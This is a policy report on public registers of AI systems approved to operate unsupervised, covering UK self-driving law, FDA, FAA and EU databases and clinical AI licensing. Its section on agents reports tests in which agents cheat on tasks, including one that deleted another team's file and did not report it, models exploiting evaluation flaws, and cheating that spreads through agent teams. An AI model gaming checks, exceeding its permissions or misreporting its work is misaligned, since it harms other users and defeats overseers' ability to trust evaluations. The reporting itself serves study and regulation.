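# Government registers of AI systems approved to operate without human monitoring

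## What an approval register is and which lists exist today

An approval register is a public list, kept by a regulator, of AI systems that may operate without a person watching each decision. Each entry names a system and the setting it is approved for, which means the task, users, places and conditions that the approval covers. Engineers who build driverless vehicles call this setting the operational design domain. A disclosure register is weaker because makers or users declare their systems on it, but the regulator does not approve them.

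Driverless taxis are one example of where a register entry would be useful. Several companies are testing them in London and hope to carry passengers before the end of 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). When the report was published in October, no European city had such a service. A passenger could learn from an entry that a regulator had judged this model fit to drive itself, on which roads and in what conditions, and which company answers for its behaviour (the responsible entity). An insurer would check the same entry for the limits of the approval, because a crash outside the approved setting is a different risk from one inside it. A hospital considering software to renew prescriptions would want to know which drugs and patients the approval covers, and whether a doctor must still sign.

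An entry based on how well a car drives would not show how passengers would be protected if they were assaulted or fell ill with no driver present. The committee heard no convincing plans for protecting them.

### Four arrangements of human oversight

"Unsupervised" can mean several things, so a register needs a fixed meaning for it. People oversee AI systems in four main ways:

- A person approves each decision. The software proposes a renewal, and the pharmacy receives nothing until a doctor signs.
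- A person watches and can intervene. A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a test car, ready to brake.
- A person is on call. The car drives itself and contacts a remote centre when it meets a blocked road, or the software passes an unusual patient to a doctor.
- People audit afterwards. A pharmacist checks a sample of last month's renewals, all of which have already taken effect.

An AI system is unsupervised when no one reviews each decision before it takes effect or watches live, ready to correct it. A system still counts as unsupervised if staff are on call to help or audit its decisions later.

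British law sets nearly the same boundary. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car with an alert safety driver therefore doesn't meet the definition, even if the driver rarely touches the wheel. Neither does a car that someone watches over a video link, ready to stop it, because the definition depends on what the person is doing and not on where they sit.

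Cars that may hand control back to a person are a harder case. The Act allows for features that need a "user-in-charge", someone in the vehicle who may have to take over. The car issues a "transition demand", and the user then has a set period to take control. The minister must design the rules so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, the car keeps driving safely and legally throughout that period and stays safe if the user never responds. The car's driving up to the end of the period counts as unsupervised because the user, though in the driving seat, is only on call. If the car's safety depended on the user paying attention, the user would in effect be supervising it.

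A person may also approve every decision while hardly reviewing any of them, like a doctor who signs off on several hundred renewals an hour. A register based on the formal arrangement will omit that system because it counts as supervised.

### What a regulator can grant

Regulators use several legal instruments to allow a product or service, which differ in who makes the judgement and what it covers.

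In type approval, an authority tests a design before sale, and its approval covers every unit built to that design. Under the British Act, which borrows this idea, the minister may authorise a single vehicle or every vehicle of a described type. The minister must word the description so that the safety assessment applies equally to every vehicle that fits it.

In this report, clearance means permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a medical device, whichever route the maker uses. Strictly, the word applies only to the route in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA clears a device for an intended use, which may well be to assist a radiologist who still reads every scan, so clearance by itself is not evidence that the device can work alone.

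A declaration of compliance is a maker's formal statement that its product meets a standard. A regulator may accept the declaration instead of testing the product itself, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for certain drone flights over people, known as Categories 2 and 3. The applicant must show compliance using a method the FAA has accepted, but may develop that method itself (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026).

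An operator licence is issued to the company that runs a service. London's driverless taxis will need a permit of this sort, which the government can grant only with the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 … and section 93* gives 15 May 2026 as the permit scheme's start date. The Act also provides for a separate licence for companies whose vehicles travel with nobody in charge on board. Such a company would have to be reputable and financially sound, and would be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey.

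Enforcement discretion is a regulator's decision not to enforce a requirement for the time being. The FDA has long taken this approach to some low-risk health apps. The regulator has made no finding that the individual product is safe, and it can reverse its decision.

An entry on an approval register could be based on a type approval, a clearance or an accepted declaration. The entry could usefully include the operator's licence as well, but the licence would be a poor substitute for any of these, since a well-run company can operate a bad machine. Products that are on sale only through enforcement discretion do not belong on the register, because readers would assume they had been approved.

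### The lists that exist

No country appears to have a general approval register covering AI systems across many fields, although a narrow or local one may have escaped notice. There are only a handful of lists for particular industries and one broad disclosure register.

| List | Who keeps it | What an entry attests | Does it mark unsupervised use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register of automated vehicle authorisations | Secretary of State | The minister considers the vehicle able to drive itself safely and legally in stated places and circumstances | Yes, by definition; not yet in force |
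| UK register of operators of vehicles with nobody in charge | To be settled by regulations | The company holds a licence to run such journeys | Yes, but for the company and not the vehicle; not yet in force |
| FDA list of AI-enabled medical devices | FDA | The device met the requirements for sale, for its intended use | No |
| FAA list of drone declarations | FAA | The maker declared that the model meets the rule, and the FAA accepted the declaration | No; a human pilot remains in command |
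| EU database of high-risk AI systems | European Commission | The maker registered the system and supplied its own paperwork | No |

The British register of vehicle authorisations comes closest to an approval register. The UK Parliament gave it unusual legal force by making an authorisation take effect only when it enters the register, so an unlisted vehicle is not authorised. Each entry must name the responsible entity, and the minister must amend the entry as soon as possible after any suspension or withdrawal.

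The Act provides for a register, but the relevant part was not yet in force in June 2026. Under the Act, the minister also cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, which needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament. That statement was still a draft in September, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government aims to put the Act into effect in 2027, according to its page on the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. If the London taxis start on the companies' timetable, they will first operate under an operator's permit, and passengers will have no register entry to look up.

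The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list has hundreds of entries, each based on a decision by the regulator. The agency says the listed devices have met the applicable requirements for sale, including a review of overall safety and effectiveness. The list's six columns give the date of the decision, the submission number, the device, the company, the medical panel that led the review and a product code. No column shows whether a clinician must check the device's output. To find out, a hospital would have to follow the link to the device's record and look in the summary, if there is one. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive.

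The drone list covers models rather than individual decisions about autonomy. *Which Drones Have Been Approved for Remote ID?*, by the drone pilot training company Pilot Institute, describes it as a continuously updated list of models with approved declarations. Some declarations concern flights over people, and others concern Remote ID, a rule that drones must broadcast their identity. Neither kind concerns flying without human monitoring. In its paperwork for the rule on flights over people, the FAA (2024) makes the remote pilot in command responsible for checking that the aircraft is on an accepted declaration before it flies. This requirement is worth copying because it gives someone a duty to consult the list when it matters.

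### The EU database of high-risk AI systems

The European Union's list has the widest scope of these, and it is a disclosure register. It comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 71 requires the European Commission to set up and maintain the database with the member states (European Commission, *Article 71*). Article 49 specifies who must register (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 49 Registration*).

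The duty falls mainly on providers, the Act's term for companies that develop AI systems or put their own name on them. Before selling a system or putting it into service, a provider must register itself and the system if the system's use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes biometric identification, education, hiring and the management of workers, access to public benefits and credit, policing, migration and the courts. Providers mostly do not have to register AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices.

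Providers must also register a system with an Annex III use if they conclude, under Article 6(3), that it poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. Outsiders can therefore see which companies have exempted their own systems.

Public authorities that use a high-risk system must register as users and record their use of it, while private companies may register voluntarily. A job applicant could therefore find a recruitment tool in the database without learning which employers use it.

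Registration involves little checking. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a provider first proves its identity and then fills in an online form for each system. For a high-risk system, it attaches the instructions for use and a copy of its declaration of conformity, which is its own statement that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission also asks for a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, but only for biometric systems. At no step does an official test the system or decide whether it may run unsupervised. Article 14 of the Act instead requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

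A system is in the database because its use is on the list of risky ones, or because its maker says it should not count as risky. A reader who finds it on an official EU website could easily assume that it has been approved.

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access, and their entries hold fewer details. Safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, go into national registers instead.

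In August 2026 the European Commission had a trial site online, labelled "POC", usually short for "proof of concept". But the Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* described it as the official database under Article 71, offering "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". The site cannot provide that view, because private users are free not to register, and people outside government also cannot see the closed section.

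The EU has since amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, says it entered into force on 27 July. According to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the negotiations, the Commission had wanted to drop the registration of self-exempted systems, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, restored it. They also shortened the form, so providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption or list the countries where the system is on sale. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the public can no longer see the provider's explanation,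 which was the most useful part of the entry for anyone who wanted to challenge the exemption.

It is unclear when the duty to register begins. The European Parliament and Council postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. Article 49 is in a section they did not postpone, so on a literal reading the duty to register began in August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that define a high-risk system and the general list of providers' duties, which includes registration. A provider could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to register until those rules apply. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* quotes a press report that noted the same conflict and found that registration appeared to have been delayed to the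 second half of 2027. The later date fits the structure of the Act better.

Even then the database will fill slowly, because high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply are exempt from the Act until their makers significantly change the design. Until then, makers may keep selling new units of the same model. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

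## Deciding whether to keep an approval register at all

A legislature that wants to deal with unsupervised AI has five main options, and only two of them involve a public list of systems.

| Option | What the regulator decides before use | What a patient or passenger gets |
|---|---|---|
| Approval register | Whether this system may run unsupervised in this setting | An entry to look up, with the limits of the approval |
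| Disclosure register | Nothing | Proof that the system exists, and its maker's name |
| Licences for operators only | Whether the company is fit to run the service | A vetted company, which chooses its own systems |
| Ban on unsupervised use | That no system may run this way | A responsible human, if one is available |
| Liability afterwards | Nothing | A right to sue once harmed |

A legislature can choose differently for each use of AI. Utah allows AI to prescribe some drugs, while California forbids using AI to deny insurance coverage, as Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, noted in a 2026 interview with two of its researchers. A legislature can also combine options, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does by providing for both approved vehicles and licensed operators.

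### The case for approval before use

Supporters of approval argue that companies have less reason to follow the rules when nobody can stop a sale. The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the technology industry, points out in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that a drug company cannot sell a medicine until the regulator agrees. The company therefore has a strong motive to obey the law and to produce evidence that the drug works. AI companies instead face fines after a violation, which the richest can treat as a routine expense.

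Liability has a similar weakness, because a court can award damages only to someone who knows that a machine harmed them and can prove it. If software renews a prescription that slowly damages a patient's kidney, the patient may never connect the two. Approval requires the company to produce and pay for evidence of safety before anyone is harmed.

Other dangerous industries already need government approval. In a passage reproduced in the AI Now Institute's collection of views on AI licensing, Markus Anderljung and colleagues propose a government licence for deploying the most advanced AI models widely. They compare it with the permissions that governments require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

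Approval doesn't have to be public to have these effects, since a regulator could write to the applicant privately. Publishing it helps the people who must rely on the decision. A small clinic can't run a trial of prescribing software, and a passenger can't test a taxi's brakes, but both can look up whether the system has been approved.

### Licensing clinical AI like a clinician

The most detailed proposals for approving unsupervised AI come from medicine. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) starts from a mismatch between medical device rules and large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, but a single language model can both help with diagnosis and answer patients' letters. One company may build the model, a second adapt it and a third add a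 plug-in, and device rules don't make clear who is responsible for the result.

Their answer is to license such a system much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. Penn LDI reproduces their comparison of the two schemes, in which the system would go through these steps:

- It passes an "AI national board examination" in predefined skills.
- It works under supervision at a nationally accredited centre, as a newly qualified doctor does in a residency.
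- It receives a licence listing its functions, the patients it may serve and how independently it may act.
- Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow on its own premises, and can switch the system off.
- It sits updated tests every year, and the licensing board reviews data on its clinical performance.

A board could put a system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence. The FDA could still assess systems before sale, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline, and a federal body could harmonise their standards.

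The proposal includes a public database of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them. If a model was not listed, a hospital could not tell whether it had a clean record or had never been licensed. An approval register would show whether the model had been licensed, and the same entry could include its disciplinary history.

Bressman and colleagues thought in 2025 that letting AI practise independently "may still be a stretch". Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, go further and design a licence for systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Their main reason is the shortage of doctors. Alon Bergman told Penn LDI that AI that helps doctors work faster can add only so much, because the number of doctors still sets the limit and having each doctor see more patients worsens burnout. Only systems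 that handle some care with little or no supervision can add capacity.

Bergman gave the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would last one or two years and cover a defined scope in that setting. The system might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.

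The certificate Bergman proposes is almost an entry on an approval register, since it has a named system, a setting, limits and an expiry date. Bergman wants a new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developer fees, to issue the certificates, and wants Congress to make them binding on the states.

Three editors, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, replied to the Bressman proposal in the same issue of the journal (*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They liked its flexibility and called it "a clever thought experiment", but said it left several problems unsettled. Someone must still examine how each model could cause harm before anyone uses it, so some central regulation would probably have to continue. The proposal also doesn't settle who is responsible for treatment that an AI chooses, or who pays for its errors. Medical boards are good at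 judging doctors, but the editors doubted how far anyone could build a similar body with the expertise to judge software. They also thought existing rules adequate for many single-purpose tools.

The strongest argument against a register is that the board running it may lack the expertise to judge AI systems. A medical board can draw on a century of shared experience of how doctors fail, and most of its members are doctors. A board that licenses AI would start with little comparable knowledge of how AI systems fail, and a weak board's list would look as authoritative as a strong board's.

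### The model Clinical AI Services Act

State legislators already have a draft law to work from. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American think tank, and its second version came out on 17 August. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted the *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft. It becomes the council's policy only if the board approves it.

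The case for the Act is that AI will enter healthcare whatever legislators do, and that delay also harms patients. Rural hospitals are closing, and patients wait dangerously long for diagnoses. Developers must either spend years seeking federal device approval or release consumer apps that nobody regulates. The Act's remedy is a state licence for a new kind of healthcare provider, a company that delivers care through AI.

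Each licence has a class, which depends on the legal basis for the service:

- Class A covers services that the state regulates as the practice of medicine and that do not rely on FDA clearance.
- Class B covers software whose lawful use rests mainly on FDA clearance. A company with clearance for the specific use is automatically eligible.
- Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis.

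The licence also has an autonomy level from L0 to L3. L0 is for tools that need no licence but whose makers want one, for example to bill for the service separately. L1 covers advice on critical or urgent conditions. At L2 the system diagnoses or treats under a clinician who can still intervene, and at L3 it may diagnose, treat and prescribe with no human supervising each case.

L3 is unsupervised use by any definition. L2 is less clear because the Act doesn't specify how closely the clinician must follow the case. If the clinician could intervene but isn't watching, L2 is unsupervised use too. L2 and L3 systems may both order prescription drugs other than controlled substances. A register that adopted these levels would need a stricter definition of L2.

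New companies start with a provisional licence, normally for two years. During that time the division director can limit where a company operates, how many patients it treats and which conditions it treats, and can require doctors to review a set number of cases. Despite any limits on places and patient numbers, the company may, with a doctor's referral or attestation and the patient's consent, treat anyone in the state who has several chronic conditions, lives in an area short of health professionals, or cannot get timely access to a suitable clinician. In a rural state that could be a large share of the people who would want the service.

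To move to a full licence, the company must show that its system performs at least as well as human clinicians. The Act also caps some damages during the provisional period.

Two of the Act's provisions protect applicants from a slow or hostile regulator. The director has 30 days to say whether an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the research needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the applicant automatically receives a provisional licence once a company official has sworn that it meets the minimum requirements. The licence lasts 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first.

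The other provision requires two-thirds of an advisory board to approve any rule or benchmark that materially narrows what licensed companies may do or makes it materially harder to enter the market. The director must also find substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that the rule is the least restrictive way to deal with it. The board has nine members, all appointed by the governor: four healthcare professionals, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as technology, ethics and patient safety. Approval takes six votes, so any four members can block a restriction. The Act does not impose these requirements for loosening a rule.

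The rule is meant to stop doctors from using the board to keep out competitors, a real risk when four of its members are practitioners. But it applies equally when a safety benchmark proves too low. The director would need substantial evidence of danger to raise the benchmark, and the best evidence might be the injuries that a higher one would have prevented.

Deadlines are easier to defend, because an applicant that waits three years for an answer has in effect been refused without reasons, and patients who would have benefited lose out too. But granting a licence automatically when the regulator misses the deadline is a poor way to enforce it, because the regulator is most likely to be late on the systems that are hardest to assess. Before treating anyone, an L3 company must obtain the patient's acknowledgement that the state has licensed it. With an automatic licence, that statement would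 be true even though no official had finished checking the system. A legislature could instead keep the deadline and penalise the regulator for missing it, by making it refund the fee or pass the file to a second reviewer.

As it stands, the Act would not create an approval register. It licenses companies but does not require a published list of them. Companies must record every version of their algorithm and keep each record unaltered for two years. However, the Act exempts components that companies cannot inspect, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. In many products, the language model would be the part that makes the clinical judgement.

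A state's power to act alone is also uncertain. The Act treats clinical AI as medical practice, which states regulate, rather than as a device, which the FDA regulates, but it does not permit anything that federal law expressly prohibits. A Class A company could still end up in a dispute with the FDA over whether its product is a device. Bergman told Penn LDI that states should leave certifying clinical competence to a federal body and focus on supervision, enforcement and scope of practice.

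### Objections to approving unsupervised systems

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes removing the doctor at all. In an interview with Fortune about Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, its chief executive, John Whyte, said that physicians "must remain responsible for clinical decisions" (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). He argued that even a small error rate does real harm at scale, and that routine care requires someone who can recognise "when something isn't routine at all".

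A regulator may approve software only for simple prescription renewals, but the software itself has to detect when a patient's case is no longer simple. The limits of the approval therefore depend on how well the software does this. A driverless car has the same problem in fog, though it can at least measure visibility.

This is a reason to test how well a system recognises the cases it should hand over, and to refuse approval if it does so badly. It does not show that every system will fail the test. A system that makes one serious mistake in 10,000 renewals will make 100 in a million. Whether that is too many depends on how many doctors would make in the same million, and how many patients would run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. The AMA also represents the people whose work is at stake, so its claims deserve close examination, as do those of companies that want to sell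 the replacement.

Under a ban, some doctors will sign the software's decisions without reading them if it is usually right, which is another drawback that the ban's supporters seldom mention.

A register may also protect whichever companies get onto it first. Under the model Act, an applicant needs malpractice insurance (the Act gives $1 million per incident as an example), a bond of at least $50,000, a medical director, background checks on its larger owners, and a funded plan for closing down. A large company can afford all of this. For a newcomer, the performance data may be a bigger obstacle than the expense, because it must treat patients to produce the data and needs a licence to treat them. Once a register exists, hospitals and insurers may refuse unlisted systems even for uses where the law does not require listing.

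A regulator can reduce some of this effect on competition by publishing its tests so that newcomers know what to aim for, charging small companies less, and accepting approvals from elsewhere, as the model Act does for licences from states with similar rules. But evidence of safety costs money to produce however efficient the regulator is, and a register that kept the cost low by requiring little evidence would not be worth consulting. Nobody can say how large the effect on competition would be, because no general register is in operation.

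The last objection is that the state would be promising something it cannot deliver. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the White House's arrangements for evaluating the most advanced AI models before release. Officials had kept Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market for weeks, and OpenAI had reportedly delayed a model at the government's request. Cato complained that no one knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. It argued that the arrangement had become an "FDA for AI" in practice, with most of the faults of a formal one.

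An approval without a published standard deserves criticism, because applicants cannot prepare for it and the public cannot check it. Even with a clear standard, an entry in the register can lead readers to expect more than the evidence supports. Bergman cited the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to show that good results reported by a vendor do not guarantee good results among a hospital's own patients. Bergman regards local testing as non-negotiable even for a federally certified system. A listing can spare a hospital the first round of tests, but a hospital that skips local testing because of it would be worse off than one with no list.

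### Agents whose tasks are not fixed

It is hard to say what a regulator would be approving in an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with software tools. Unlike a prescription system, which has a single task, an agent may book travel, rewrite a database and answer customers in the same afternoon.

Carpenter and Ezell studied this difficulty for the most advanced general-purpose models in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a scheme in which the government requires a minimum of experiments on a product and makes a licence depend at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple version of this scheme would suit these models badly. Their reasons include that the product is hard to define, that nobody can put probabilities on the harms, and that risks may spread from one place to another.

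The first two problems ease if the regulator approves a deployment instead of a model. A deployment is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and the job it does. Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model to handle refunds, and the agent can only read orders and pay back up to £50. The task has limits, the possible losses are easy to list, and a regulator could test the agent on thousands of old cases. Bergman made a similar point about the White House's reviews, which examine models. In medicine, Bergman said, the risk arises where someone deploys the system.

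A register that approves models job by job would be long, since one model might need a separate entry for each of several hundred jobs. It would also have to exclude agents that take whatever task they are given, which many companies most want to sell. No finite set of tests covers an open-ended job, and a buyer would learn almost nothing from an entry that read "approved for office work".

Recent measurements show why naming individual systems is useful but not enough. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, either by passing the automatic check without properly doing the work or by doing something off limits to complete it. Researchers call this reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes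 an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
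| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer would learn little about an agent from a licence granted to its developer. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, so even a product name is too vague without the version number. These differences are a good reason to keep a register that identifies exact systems.

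These figures are a weaker argument for having the state approve AI systems, because a private company, Gray Swan, produced them and anyone can read them for free. A regulator could demand access to the system as deployed, set a pass mark and keep failing systems off the market. Unlike Gray Swan, it would not sell private evaluations to AI developers, although Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

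The figures also cannot serve as a pass mark. They are averages over invented scenarios, and an agent's rate at a real job could be higher or lower. A rate of 0.8% would be intolerable in an agent that moves large sums of money, while 8% might be acceptable in one that drafts notes for a person to check. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small gaps between models mean little. Models also rank differently depending on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material an agent reads.

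A model that cheats can make its approval test unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations. The institute warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model may seem to have completed a hard task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

Carpenter and Ezell's worry about risks that spread now has experimental support. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in groups and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When they could see that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those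 with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A regulator that tested one of these agents alone could record a low rate and approve it, but that rate would no longer hold once the agent joined a team. A register entry would have to state which other agents the system may work with, and the regulator would have to include them in its tests. Where agents from many companies interact freely, no regulator could test all the combinations.

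A disclosure register is more realistic for general-purpose models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries of the most advanced models and deliberately leaves out licensing and mandatory standards. Developers would register a model before release, report details such as its size, training data and test results, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Businesses that use a model would have to check that it was registered, and developers that failed to register would pay a percentage of their turnover. The aim is to give governments basic knowledge of which models exist and whom to hold responsible, which they could use to develop later rules.

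An approval register would help a regulator that approves deployments, because the regulator could see which approved systems share a model and would know which ones to check when that model turned out to have a fault. Parts of the register would be confidential, and a hospital could not rely on it to decide whether to trust a system.

### When a register is worth its cost

An approval register is worth building for a type of system that meets four conditions.

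1. The task is bounded. The regulator can describe the job, the users and the conditions closely enough for an outsider to tell when the system has left them.
2. The harm is measurable. Someone can count the crashes or wrong doses, and can compare them with what people do in the same job.
3. The version is identifiable. The regulator can establish that the system in use is the one it tested, including any model that another company supplies.
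4. Buyers cannot judge for themselves. They lack the data, the skill or the time to test the system before relying on it.

Driverless taxis meet all four conditions. The roads and weather can be specified, police and insurers already record crashes, an authorisation can describe the vehicle, and passengers cannot test it. Prescription renewals for a fixed list of drugs meet the first and last conditions. Harm is harder to count because a bad renewal may show up weeks later in a different hospital, and it may be unclear which version is running if the software relies on an outside language model that its supplier can change. A regulator could address both problems by requiring follow-up data and a fixed version of the model.

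An office agent that accepts any task fails the first condition. In practice it therefore fails the second too, because nobody can list the harms to count. Disclosure, a licence for the operator and liability suit it better until its owner limits the tasks it accepts. Software that a large bank buys to detect fraud may pass the first three conditions but fail the fourth, because the bank has the data and staff to test it. If the software wrongly freezes accounts, there may still be a case for requiring approval to protect customers, but the bank would learn little from a public list.

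## Writing and publishing an entry

An entry should let a stranger tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the regulator approved, and whether it is working within its limits. "Acme driverless taxi, approved 2027" does neither, because Acme may have changed the software since then and nobody can tell which roads the approval covers. Most systems need eight pieces of information:

- **System and version:** the model of the machine and the software release that the regulator assessed.
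- **Function:** what the system does without review, such as "renews prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets". "Supports clinicians" is too vague.
- **Approved setting:** the places, users and circumstances.
- **Conditions:** what the company must do to keep the approval.
- **Responsible entity:** the company that answers for the system's behaviour, and the operator if that is a different company.
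- **Remaining human role:** who is on call, what they may do and how fast they must respond.
- **Evidence summary:** what the tests measured, on how many cases and against what comparator.
- **Dates:** the approval, the latest change and the next review.

The approved setting and the conditions are easy to confuse. "No driving in fog" limits the setting, while "send a recovery crew within 30 minutes" is a condition. A taxi that drives in fog is operating outside its approval. If the crew arrives late, the company has broken a rule, but the taxi was still driving in a setting where the regulator had judged it safe.

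Limits also have to be measurable. An entry should say "visibility of at least 100 metres" rather than "good weather", because a passenger and a police officer could disagree about what counts as good. Britain may require vehicles to recognise when they are outside their approved setting, for example because of the weather or the type of road, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). Vehicles could do this only for limits they can detect.

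### What Britain will authorise

A self-driving vehicle in Britain will need two approvals. Type approval covers its technical safety, security and environmental performance, and authorisation covers whether it can drive itself safely and legally. The Vehicle Certification Agency will handle both.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, an authorisation covers a vehicle's "features", meaning the particular kinds of self-driving it can do. The minister may list two features separately if each is a distinct capability. A car might drive itself on motorways with someone in the driving seat, for instance, and also park itself with nobody aboard. For each feature, the UK Parliament requires the authorisation to specify:

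- whether it needs a user-in-charge, the person in the vehicle who may have to take over
- how it is switched on and off
- the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally

The locations can include places other than roads, such as car parks. If a vehicle has several features, it must be possible to tell which one, if any, is engaged at a given moment. Insurers need to know this after a crash to establish whether the car or a person was driving.

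A user-in-charge must be awake, in the driving seat, licensed and sober. They don't have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, but not a mobile phone. The Act doesn't set how much time they have to take over after the car alerts them. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of 10 seconds, and the Department for Transport has asked whether Britain should also set a figure. An entry should give the period for each feature, because someone with 10 seconds to take over can't safely become as absorbed in a film as someone with a minute.

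If a feature needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The operator may have to track its vehicles, send help and advise the driving software from a remote centre. The software still makes the final driving decisions when it receives advice. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes, so that part of the journey is supervised.

One journey can include both self-driving and remote driving. The department gives the example of a lorry that drives itself on motorways and A-roads, while a remote driver takes it along the smaller roads to the depot. The entry would need a map of the stretches approved for self-driving, or a reader might assume that the lorry could drive itself for the whole journey.

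The Act calls the responsible entity the "authorised self-driving entity". Its general duty is to make sure the vehicle continues to meet the legal standard for driving itself. The department's test of financial standing would include whether the company can pay for software updates throughout the vehicle's life. One company may be both the responsible entity and the operator, but an entry should still list both roles so that people know whom to contact. A passenger stuck in a stationary taxi needs the operator's phone number, but a complaint about how the taxi drives, such as one from a pedestrian it nearly hit, should go to the responsible entity.

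### What the British register will show

The register could be much less informative than the authorisations it is based on. The only detail that section 10 of the Act expressly requires in each entry is the identity of the responsible entity. The public will be able to see the mode and locations of each feature only if the minister publishes those parts of the authorisation.

In a call for evidence that ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, the department asked what else the register should record and how people would expect to use it. It also asked whether geofencing, a software boundary that keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area, should have a role in approving the setting, and how users-in-charge should learn of changes to an authorisation. The government had not published a response by 28 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

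The most useful additions would be the software version, a summary of the evidence and a review date. The Act does not expressly require an authorisation to include any of these, but it does require an end date for a passenger permit, the permission under which London's driverless taxis will run.

The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. The dates below come from the legislation, Simmons & Simmons, and Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

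| Provision | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Vehicle authorisation, the register and operator licences | Not in force in June 2026; the government plans full implementation in 2027 |
| Sections 55 and 56 | Tampering with self-driving equipment, and unsuitable vehicle parts, including software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Most of Part 5 | Passenger permits | In force since 15 May 2026, but without the section on civil sanctions for breaking permit rules |
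| Section 93 | Information from traffic authorities about local traffic rules | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Regulations under section 78 | Words reserved for self-driving vehicles | In force from 7 January 2027 |

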